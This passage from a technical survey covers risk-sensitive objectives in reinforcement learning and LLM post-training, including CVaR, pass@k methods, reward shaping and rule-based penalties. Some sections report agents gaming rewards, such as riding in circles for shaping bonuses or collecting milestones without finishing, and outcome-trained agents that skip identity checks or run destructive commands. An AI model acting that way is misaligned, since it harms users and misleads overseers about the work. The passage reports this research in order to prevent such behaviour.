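Distributional reinforcement learning applies this to many quantiles at once. For each state and action, a network predicts the distribution of possible future returns. It learns by comparing its predictions with the next reward plus a return drawn from the predicted distribution at the next state. Averaging the lowest fifth of the predicted quantiles estimates CVaR at α = 0.2, and the same network can estimate it for other values of α. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues point out that these methods usually still choose actions by their mean, so learning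 the distribution does not by itself make an agent cautious. Greenberg and colleagues also found that distributional methods have limitations like those of the CVaR gradient.

### One episode or many steps

Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step optimises a different objective from the CVaR of the whole episode.

Take a ten-step episode in which each step independently loses 10 with probability 0.2. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes on any one step is a certain loss of 10. An agent that applies CVaR again at every step, working backwards from the end, therefore values the episode at −100. That is the result of losing on all ten steps, which happens about once in ten million episodes. The worst fifth of whole episodes average only −38. Step-level risk makes planning easier because each decision depends only on what lies ahead, but the caution compounds with the length of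 the task. (Entropic risk avoids this discrepancy when there is no discounting.)

Under episode-level CVaR, the agent's attitude to risk depends on how the episode has gone. With y fixed at 0, the agent maximises its average final total, with each total capped at 0 before averaging. Suppose its last choice is between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If its total so far is −5, it takes the sure 5, which brings it to 0, because the gamble gives a capped average of −2.5. If its total is −20, every outcome is below the cap, so it takes the gamble for its higher mean. If its total is already 0 or more, it is indifferent between the two. An agent trained this way can therefore stop being cautious after heavy losses.

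As with the variance penalty, ordinary planning works for a fixed y once the state includes the running total. Bäuerle and Ott took this approach in 2011, but Luo and Delage note that it makes the reward sparse, since it arrives only at the end. Many practical methods leave the running total out of the state, and Tamar and colleagues still obtained sensible play in Tetris without it.

### Rare bad answers from language models

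In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. Training for a high average score lets many excellent answers make up for an occasional terrible one.

In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse RLHF, which samples answers, ranks them by reward and updates the model on the lowest-scoring ones. It selects the worst answers to each prompt separately, so a prompt that always gets poor answers doesn't crowd out the others. Their tasks included finishing film reviews positively and continuing text without toxicity. Each model is trained with a single α, so changing it requires retraining.

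In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input. During training, a second network estimates the VaR for each prompt and α, and this estimate serves as y in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the model's size.

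Their main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. They trained it at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The table gives CVaR on a safety dataset covering 19 kinds of harm and on film reviews, where the score is a classifier's probability that the review is positive. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
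|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α matched to the test | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matches models trained separately for each test. When another language model compared the safety answers, it chose those from the separately trained models 52 to 56% of the time.

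The effect on average reward is less clear. The worst 80% is the closest of these measures to a plain average. On reviews, training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 lowers the worst-80% score by 0.10, but the standard deviation over five runs is about 0.25. On safety, the more cautious model scores higher on both measures, so there is no visible reduction in average reward.

Some of the review figures are also inconsistent. For the model trained at α = 0.9, the reported averages are 0.29 over the worst 20% of answers and 0.89 over the worst 80%. The answers in between would then have to average 1.09, which is impossible for a probability. The review results are therefore weak evidence about the trade-off.

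An α of 0.1 still covers one answer in ten. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses much rarer failures, since a fault that appears once in a million answers matters to a service with billions of queries. Ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it, so as the model improves, it learns less about its remaining faults.

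Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find those faults. Its target is the main model's own distribution, reweighted towards low rewards:

target probability ∝ main model's probability × exp(−β × reward)

If one answer in 10,000 scores −5 and the rest score 5, then with β = 1 the bad answer makes up 69% of the target distribution. Each update combines an ordinary policy gradient, which maintains the average reward, with a step that lowers the main model's probability of the bad answers found. Unlike CeSoR, the method doesn't need control over the environment.

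In a first test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. With standard methods, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

They then trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted an answer as bad if the reward model scored it below −5 for SmolLM, where scores ran roughly from −7 to 7, or below −7 for Llama, where they ran roughly from −10 to 10. For comparison, they plotted the share of bad answers against average return, which included a penalty for drifting from the original model.

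RePULSe gave the better trade-off with the larger model. With the smaller one, it did so only where bad answers were already rare, so a developer interested mainly in the average would gain little. Measuring CVaR instead of the share of bad answers led to similar conclusions. RePULSe also appeared to make the models harder to attack with adversarial text, though that test used only ten prompts.

RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the other methods. Halving the updates did little harm because they had chosen strong drift penalties that let training nearly converge. With weaker penalties, the standard methods still performed much better than RePULSe when given their full number of updates. RePULSe also creates a model that specialises in harmful answers, and a developer would have to keep that model secure.

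Whether RePULSe reduces one-in-a-million failures remains untested. Each Llama evaluation sampled 10,000 answers, too few to measure a failure rate that low.

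## Risk-sensitive objectives applied to a success-or-failure signal

The last two sections applied risk-sensitive objectives to returns that can take many values. In most RLVR, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On a single task, the probability of success p then determines the distribution of the return, so any objective computed from that distribution is a function of p alone.

For expected utility, the function is

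(1 − p) U(0) + p U(1) = U(0) + p [U(1) − U(0)]

This rises in a straight line with p for any utility function that values success above failure, however curved the function is. Entropic risk, the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, becomes

(1/β) log(1 − p + p e^β)

A policy that succeeds half the time scores 0.28 at β = −2 and 0.72 at β = 2. But at either setting the score rises with the success probability p, so risk-averse and risk-seeking agents rank all policies in the same order as the plain mean does.

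The mean-variance objective can change the order, and for the worse. The variance of a 0-or-1 return is p(1 − p), so the objective is

p − λp(1 − p)

If λ is greater than 1, this objective falls as p rises from 0 to (λ − 1)/(2λ). At λ = 2 that point is 25%, and a learner that starts below it moves towards never succeeding, as in the earlier choice between a sure 0 and a sure 10. In the single-episode update given earlier, a success has a weight of 1 − λ(1 − 2p). If λ = 2 and the learner succeeds 10% of the time, the weight is −0.6, so each success makes the actions that led to it less likely.

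CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, is zero until the success probability p exceeds 1 − α, and then equals 1 − (1 − p)/α. At α = 0.2, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time scores zero, the same as one that always fails, while a policy that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.5. Below 80%, the learner has no gradient to follow, which is the tail barrier described in the previous section.

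None of these objectives can make an agent careful about how it fails, because every failure scores 0. To make the agent cautious, the designer has to give at least one more outcome its own score, such as an abstention, a partial result or damage.

Graded scores also lose this information if the trainer converts them to successes and failures. Russo's faithful labels, which turn a return of 0.6 into a success 60% of the time, preserve only the mean. A certain return of 0.6 gives a label with a variance of 0.24, while a 30% chance of a return of 1 gives a label with a variance of 0.21, so the certain return looks riskier when judged by its labels.

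### Weights across tasks

Risk-sensitivity still has an effect when training covers many tasks. If the trainer applies an objective f to each task's success rate p and averages the results, the update for a task is f′(p) times the gradient of p, so the slope f′(p) acts as a weight on the task.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and its weight is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. The table compares it with three other objectives.

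| Success rate p | Plain mean | Pass@8 | Entropic risk, β = 2 | Logarithm of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.47 | 1.1 |

Optimizing pass@8 instead of the mean success rate gives more weight to tasks the model solves less than about 26% of the time, and almost no weight to tasks it solves 90% of the time.

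The last column corresponds to MaxRL, a 2026 method that divides each advantage by the group's average reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives MaxRL's advantages as (1 − p)/p for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. As β becomes very large, the entropic objective produces the same advantages up to a constant factor.

These weights don't help with a task that the model never solves, because they multiply the gradient of p, which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. In the simplest case, where one parameter controls the choice between a right and a wrong answer, that gradient is p(1 − p). *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes this factor and finds that GRPO and RLOO concentrate on moderately difficult tasks and may stagnate on hard ones. With the same factor, pass@8 has its largest effect at a success rate of 11%.

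Researchers usually call pass@k risk-seeking because it counts only the best of several attempts at one task, but it is risk-averse about differences in success rate between tasks. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that pass@k is a concave function of p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. For a given average p, pass@k is therefore highest when p is the same on every task. Suppose one model solves two tasks 90% and 10% of the time, and another solves each of them 50% of the time. Their average success rates are equal, but their average pass@8 is 78% and 99.6%, respectively.

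Training can create a spread in success rates across starting conditions. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) followed a robot policy as it learned from 200 demonstrations of a threading task, testing each checkpoint 32 times in each of 500 starting conditions. Late in training, the policy became more reliable in some conditions and stopped succeeding at all in others. When this happens, the policy's success rate on a single attempt can keep rising while its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts falls.

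### When the best of k favours a gamble

With graded scores, pass@k generalises to max@k, the expected best score among k attempts. This objective does reward gambling on a single task. For example, with three independent attempts, an answer that always scores 0.6 has a max@k of 0.6, while one that scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0 has a max@k of about 0.66.

| Attempts k | Sure 0.6 | 30% chance of 1 |
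|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.76 |

The gamble is better than the certain result from the third attempt onwards, because repeating a certain result adds nothing while each new gamble is another chance to succeed. Entropic risk also comes to favour the gamble, but more gradually, as β increases. It values the gamble at 0.54 when β = 2, and above the certain result's 0.6 only when β exceeds about 2.6.

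Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show the effect with a policy that draws numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and can change only the mean. The reward is the square of the number if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. As k grows, the best mean moves closer to 1. More draws then exceed 1 and receive no reward, but the best of the k draws is more likely to land just below 1.

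### Sharing the credit among attempts

A trainer could optimise max@k by sampling k answers and giving each of them the best score in the group. In *RSPO*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the term "hitchhiking" for the problem with this method, which is that a wrong answer is reinforced whenever it shares a group with a right one. At k = 8 and p = 0.1, a right answer always gets a credit of 1, and a wrong answer gets an average of 0.52. The difference, multiplied by 8, is the correct weight of 3.8, so the method is right on average. But the credit that right and wrong answers share makes the updates noisy.

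RSPO and PKPO, Walder and Karkhanis' method, both avoid this by sampling n answers, with n larger than k, and considering every possible subset of k. In the version of PKPO that Walder and Karkhanis used, an answer earns credit only for raising the best score in a subset above what the others would have reached. A wrong answer never does so. A right answer does so only if all the others in the subset are wrong, which gives it an average credit of

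(k/n) × C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

where c is the number of right answers and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zhang and colleagues reach the same formula by a different derivation, so for right-or-wrong rewards the two methods give identical credits. With n = 16 and k = 8, a right answer earns 0.5 if it is the only one, 0.27 if there are two, 0.06 if there are four, and nothing if there are ten or more.

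It helps to sample more than k answers per group. If the group size n equals k, as in an earlier method, the credit is zero unless exactly one answer is right. Zhang and colleagues held k at 4, varied n from 4 to 32, and got the worst results at n = 4. They recommend an n of at least 2k.

In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition problems and measured it on five mathematics benchmarks. On all five, RSPO beat the hitchhiking method, which got worse as k rose from 2 to 8. RSPO usually did best when the k in training matched the k in testing. On the 2024 AIME problems, for example, training with k = 1 gave the best single-attempt accuracy and training with k = 8 gave the best pass@8. The pattern held for the 7-billion-parameter model and for two sets of problems newer than the models. The researchers conclude that when untrained models beat RLVR-trained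 ones over many attempts, the cause is a mismatch between the training objective and the test.

Walder and Karkhanis tested PKPO on MATH, programming and the easier public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The table gives the percentages of held-out tasks solved after training with k = 1 and then with k = 8.

| Model and tasks | 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 → 20.7 | 42.6 → 48.4 |
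| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 → 48.6 | 56.8 → 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7 → 35.8 | 61.0 → 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 → 63.6 | 72.8 → 79.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 → 26.7 | 8.2 → 44.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 → 29.7 | 8.0 → 43.1 |

On mathematics and programming, the larger k raised the score over 16 attempts by 5 to 11 points but lowered the first-attempt score by 2 to 4 points. On the puzzles it raised both scores, because ordinary training had made little progress. Gemma found at least one correct answer to only 12% of the training puzzles during ordinary training, compared with 84% for k = 8. When successes are this rare, exploring more widely matters more than the difference between the two objectives.

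Some of the figures are noisy. On average, an extra attempt can never add more than the one before it, but for Llama on programming after ordinary training, the second attempt adds 0.07 points and the third and fourth together add 1.77.

The drop in first-attempt performance may be avoidable. In another run, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model did as well as an ordinarily trained model on one attempt and better on every larger number of attempts they measured.

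### Whether wrong answers need a negative advantage

PKPO gives wrong answers zero credit and never assigns negative credit. Zhang and colleagues consider this a strength because negative updates can destabilise training, but Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) consider it a flaw in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. They prove that the credits give the correct gradient on average, but the mean credit is above zero, which adds noise that a better baseline would remove.

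Using the average credit of the other answers as a baseline biases the gradient, because each answer's score affects the others' credits. MaxPO avoids this by defining an answer's advantage as the average best score in groups of k that contain it, minus the average best score in groups of k that don't. With n = 16, k = 2 and four right answers, PKPO gives each right answer 0.80 and each wrong one 0, before a constant factor. MaxPO gives them 0.63 and −0.21, which add up to zero over all 16 answers.

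Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. With 256 attempts per problem, MaxPO's average score was 2.4% higher than PKPO's for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the Llama model, the estimated gradient variance was 77.4% lower at the end of training. GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts.

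This is the cleanest evidence on the disagreement, because PKPO and MaxPO differ only in the baseline. It also complicates the table above, because Walder and Karkhanis had to centre the rewards in their k = 1 runs to stop training from diverging. Those runs therefore had negative advantages, unlike the k = 8 runs, and part of the drop in first-attempt accuracy may come from this difference rather than the larger k.

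### RS-GRPO and exponential utility

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, apply the entropic objective to each question with a positive β. Their method, RS-GRPO, changes only the advantage:

Aᵢ = (1/β) × [exp(βrᵢ) / (group mean of exp(βr)) − 1]

With right-or-wrong rewards, this is the ordinary undivided advantage multiplied by a weight for the question. At β = 2, if two of 16 answers are right, the advantages change from +0.875 and −0.125 to +1.55 and −0.22. If 14 are right, they change from +0.125 and −0.875 to +0.06 and −0.42, so easy questions keep about half their influence, while PKPO with k = 8 would give them no weight.

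Jiang and colleagues motivate the method with an example in which a policy chooses among 100 actions with fixed rewards. One group of neighbouring actions peaks at 0.6 and another at 1.0, and the policy starts near the lower peak. Policies with β below 4 settled at 0.6, while those with β of at least 4 found the higher peak. Jiang and colleagues also prove that an ordinary update can make the best action less likely when a mediocre action beats the current average. A large enough β prevents this, but raising β further eventually slows learning. The example depends on graded rewards. No answer can score 0.6 under a right-or-wrong signal, so the language-model tests below instead measure the effect of reweighting questions.

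For those tests, they trained on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The table includes PKPO and another pass@k method, by Mahdavi and colleagues.

| Training | 1.5B model, 1 attempt | 1.5B model, 32 attempts | 7B model, 1 attempt | 7B model, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 30.5 | 4.9 | 28.7 |
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
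| RS-GRPO | 21.3 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.3 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| PKPO | 16.7 | 36.6 | – | – |

Both models are from the Qwen2.5-Math family. RS-GRPO improves on GRPO by 3 to 4.5 points over 32 attempts without a clear loss on the first attempt. Mahdavi and colleagues' method does slightly better over 32 attempts and slightly worse on a single attempt. On Qwen3-4B-Base, RS-GRPO raised the average score from 27.7 to 30.3 on a single attempt and from 48.1 to 53.1 over 32 attempts. However, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct still did worse after RS-GRPO training than the untrained models when both had very many attempts.

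Jiang and colleagues attribute PKPO's poor result to its lack of negative advantages, which they say made entropy collapse. This fits the MaxPO comparison, but Zhang and colleagues used the same credits and found that entropy stayed higher as k rose. The two set-ups differ in their data and other training details, so the lack of negative advantages can't be the whole explanation.

Jiang and colleagues also compared β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8. Larger values increased the number of training problems solved at least once but raised the average reward more slowly, so they recommend β = 2 as a compromise. Of the easy problems that the 7-billion-parameter model always solved after GRPO, 3% became slightly unreliable after RS-GRPO, while only 1% moved the other way.

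### RiskPO and bundles of questions

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe the objective in *RiskPO* as risk-averse, although it emphasises hard questions, as RS-GRPO does. The labels differ because RS-GRPO measures risk over the answers to one question, whereas RiskPO measures it over groups of questions, where low scores come mostly from hard ones.

Since one question gives only 0 or 1, Ren and colleagues put five questions in a bundle and add up the scores, for a total of 0 to 5. They sample several answers to each question and assign them to bundles at random, so that each bundle contains one answer to each of the five questions and no answer is used twice. The objective, mixed value at risk, ignores the top 20% of bundle scores, counts the middle 60% once and gives extra weight to the bottom 20%. They keep running estimates of the two cut-offs during training.

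All answers in a bundle get the same advantage, which is never positive. If the cut-offs are 2 and 4 and the lowest bundles count double, scores of 4 and 5 give an advantage of 0, and scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give −1, −2, −4 and −6. Unlike in hitchhiking, the objective therefore penalizes a right answer in a low-scoring bundle along with the wrong ones.

Ren and colleagues used RiskPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its single-attempt accuracy averaged 46.7% over six hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. About 70% of the gain over GRPO comes from the two AIME benchmarks, where RiskPO solved ten of the 30 problems on each and GRPO solved six. The gap was smaller on easier problems, at 68.3% against 66.6%.

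The bundles contribute much of that smaller gain. Without them, accuracy on the easier problems fell to 65.8%, below GRPO's, and with bundles of ten it was 66.7%. Ren and colleagues argue that bundling supplies a learning signal for questions the model always gets wrong. Bundling does produce nonzero updates for these questions, but if all the answers to a question are wrong, their advantages differ only because of the other four questions in the bundle, so on average the updates contain no information about how to solve it.

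A version that emphasised the highest scores instead of the lowest did worse. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 52% to 54%, compared with 56% for the risk-averse version, and its entropy fell sharply. This does not necessarily contradict the RS-GRPO results, because favouring high-scoring bundles favours easy questions. RiskPO's higher entropy may also come partly from its negative-only advantages, given Zhu and colleagues' findings about training on wrong answers.

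### Many attempts or one

Training for the best of k is right when a reliable check will pick the best attempt and the others do no harm. A programmer can run eight candidate patches against tests in a disposable copy of the code, and a proof checker can discard a thousand failed proofs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) goes further and keeps training a model on the single problem it has to solve, where only the best solution found matters. It uses the entropic objective and adjusts β during training, because a large β makes training unstable early on, and a small β gives almost no signal later as improvements shrink. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses the same objective to train a small model that suggests changes for a larger, fixed model to carry out.

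*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out that deployment may involve far more attempts per question than is practical in training. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists from fewer than k samples. If a service will draw 1,000 answers per question, training with 16 per question therefore can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@1,000.

The checker's errors matter more under these objectives. Suppose the model can't solve a question, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its answers. Pass@8 training treats this as a hard question with a 1% success rate and multiplies its weight by 7.5, so it reinforces the false successes more strongly than ordinary training would.

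When a user sees one answer, or an agent acts once on a live system, first-attempt accuracy matters more than pass@k. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why training for pass@k can reduce first-attempt accuracy. Both objectives rise with the success rate on any single question, but they can conflict across questions because the questions share the model's parameters. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard question from 10% to 12% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 85%. Average accuracy falls from 50% to 48.5%, but average pass@8 rises from 78% to 82%, so training for pass@8 favors the update.

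For agents that operate a computer, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, which is pᵏ for a task with success rate p. An agent with a 90% success rate succeeds on all eight runs only 43% of the time, although its pass@8 is practically 100%. The weight for this measure is kpᵏ⁻¹, the mirror image of the weight for pass@k. At k = 8, it is 3.8 for a task with a 90% success rate and almost zero for one with a 10% rate. Training on this measure would make an agent more reliable at what it already does well, but it would not teach the agent which failures do the most damage, because the measure depends only on p.

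## Rewards and penalties along the way

An outcome-only reward doesn't count harm done on the way to a success or progress made before a failure. To teach an agent about either, a designer has to score some of what happens before the end. Bonuses for progress can make a sparse signal easier to learn from, and penalties can cover harm that the outcome leaves out, but both can also change which policy is best.

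### Bonuses that cancel out

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for putting a parcel on a shelf, which ends the episode, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 each time it enters the shelf's room. Given enough time, the robot can get more reward by walking in and out of the room than by delivering the parcel. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

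Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known bugs in such bonuses to their form. Their alternative, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 1, which means no discounting, and give the robot a potential of 1 inside the room and 0 outside. Entering earns 1 and leaving costs 1, so going in and out earns nothing.

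Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has no influence over its starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

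Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode removes an incentive to stop short of the goal. Suppose success earns 1, and the potential is 1 at the goal, 0.9 just short of it and 0 far away. If the agent kept its final potential, it would earn 0.9 by stopping just short. An attempt that has a 40% chance of reaching the goal and otherwise ends far away would earn only 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8 on average.

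Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

If every episode starts in the same state, shaping moves every return by the same constant. The variance stays the same, while the mean, the CVaR and the entropic value move by that constant, so all the episode-level objectives in the earlier sections rank policies as before. The ranking can change under other curved utility functions. With a square-root utility, for example, the certain £5 beats the gamble on £11, but adding £100 to every outcome makes the gamble slightly better. If starting states differ in potential,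 those differences also add spread to the returns, which can change a ranking based on variance or on the worst episodes.

Shaping can change the effect of penalties on individual steps. The earlier episode with nine rewards of 0 and then a 10 scored −8 under a per-step variance penalty of 0.2. If its ten successive states have potentials of 0 through 9 and the end has a potential of 0, each of the first nine steps earns 1 and the last earns 10 − 9 = 1. The return is still 10, but the rewards no longer vary, so the score rises from −8 to 10. Shaping can also change the penalty on surprises. In the lottery with a draw one step before payment, a potential of 10 in the winning state moves the reward to the moment of the draw, and the ticket's score falls from 1 to −0.8.

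Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged may do little to help the agent find it. Gupta and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora that, in Q-learning, this shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of each action's value. In GRPO, it can have no effect, because all the attempts in a group start from the same state. If the trainer scores whole episodes, shaping adds the same constant to each score and the advantages don't change, so the agent still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

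### Credit for progress in failed attempts

To learn from such a group, a trainer has to give different steps different credit. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a method for this called MVPO. In one example, an agent must put a cooled mug on a countertop. All three attempts fail, but in one the agent picks up the mug and approaches the fridge, while in the others it takes the wrong object or wanders elsewhere.

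MVPO groups similar states and gives each group a potential. The potential rises with the milestones reached there, such as holding the right object, and with how often attempts that passed through the group succeeded. It falls if the agent tends to loop there. MVPO learns each milestone's weight by comparing later progress with and without it. A step's credit is the change in potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

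This is the shaping formula, but MVPO uses it as the advantage of a single step instead of adding it to the reward. Training therefore reinforces a step that raises the potential even if the agent loses that progress later, and the guarantee for shaping no longer applies. MVPO builds on GiGPO, which compares what different attempts earned after passing through the same state. To limit the risk, Zhou and Li use the potential only when all those returns are equal, and they reduce its weight as the agent improves. For example, the weight has halved once the success rate has risen from 10% to 55%, which is half of the possible improvement.

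The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The models are the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and each rate is an average of three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
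| GiGPO without division by the standard deviation | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| MVPO | 91.1% | 70.3% | 91.9% | 75.5% |

MVPO clearly helps the smaller model on ALFWorld, where it reached 40% success in 52 training steps, while GiGPO took 62 steps and GRPO took 73. For the larger model, MVPO's lead over the better version of GiGPO is about a point or less, which is within the variation between runs. The larger model also did much worse with MVPO on tasks that involve cooling something, succeeding on 68.1% of them compared with 89.3% with GiGPO.

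When Zhou and Li kept the progress credit at full strength throughout training, success on WebShop fell to 60.4%, lower than GiGPO achieved without progress credit. WebShop's partial-credit score hardly changed, probably because the agent kept collecting milestones instead of finishing the task.

Progress credit also works only if the model makes some progress. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested it on formal proofs, where a program checks each step and counts the remaining goals. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in 4.4 training iterations with credit for each goal it removed, and in 7.0 without it. A single pilot run had shown a larger speed-up, but this reversed when they repeated it. In software repair, they proposed rewarding the share of failing tests that a patch fixed. Two-thirds of the 48 tasks had only one failing test, so for those tasks this was the same as an outcome-only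 reward. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed no tests in 156 attempts.

In another of their tasks, the agent could change a protected file only after reading an access file and requesting permission. The model never tried this by itself, so rewards could not reinforce it, but a single demonstration was enough to teach it.

### Harm that the outcome does not record

Li and Shi are mainly concerned with harm that does not affect whether the task succeeds. In one of their examples, an agent that makes phone calls for a customer may settle a bill sooner by calling outside business hours or skipping a bank's identity check, and an outcome-only reward then favours these actions. They argue that a program can often recognise a forbidden action reliably even when it cannot judge whether the agent is making progress.

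In RLVP, a program checks each action against fixed rules, using only the action and the state just before it. The trainer penalises the tokens of any action that breaks a rule and credits the tokens of an action that a rule requires, such as the identity check. It keeps the outcome reward but scales it separately from these penalties and credits, so that the outcome does not drown out the rarer penalties. The full method also starts with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour and phases out the penalties and credits once the agent follows the rules consistently.

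If all the attempts in a group fail but only some break a rule, their penalties differ, so the model can still learn from the group. The same is true when all of them succeed.

On simple administration and customer-service tasks, outcome-only training produced agents that solved the task but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, nearly all episodes were free of violations and success stayed high. The more realistic test used TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into an isolated computer. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete whole folders or a database. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs with Qwen3-4B.

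| Measure | Outcome only | Outcome and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by a factor of nearly six. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions as the agent trained on the outcome alone, so it did not reduce violations by doing less.

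The effect on success is much less certain. The two success rates differ by 0.025, less than one standard deviation, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.04. Both agents fail about nine times in ten, so the test cannot show how much the penalties would lower the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation. The violation count covers only harm that someone had written a rule against.

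Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agents make phone calls for customers. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text while the two researchers directed the agent and reviewed its work by voice. Independent replication would therefore be especially useful.

Replacing the rules with a model's judgement worked badly. Li and Shi had a small model criticise its own actions, and it caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Training on its criticism left violations at 0.94 per episode and success at zero, while training on the rules reduced violations to 0.38. Success with the rules averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give, so the model did not reliably learn the task even with the rules.

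### Limiting the expected cost

A fixed penalty requires the designer to decide how much success a violation is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces that decision with a limit. If C is the total cost of the harm in an episode and d is the limit, the agent has to

maximise P(success) subject to E[C] ≤ d

A common method turns the limit back into a penalty and learns its size. The policy maximises

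P(success) − μ(E[C] − d)

and after each batch the trainer updates the multiplier μ:

μ ← max(0, μ + step size × (average cost − d))

When the agent exceeds the limit, μ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When the agent stays below it, μ falls towards zero.

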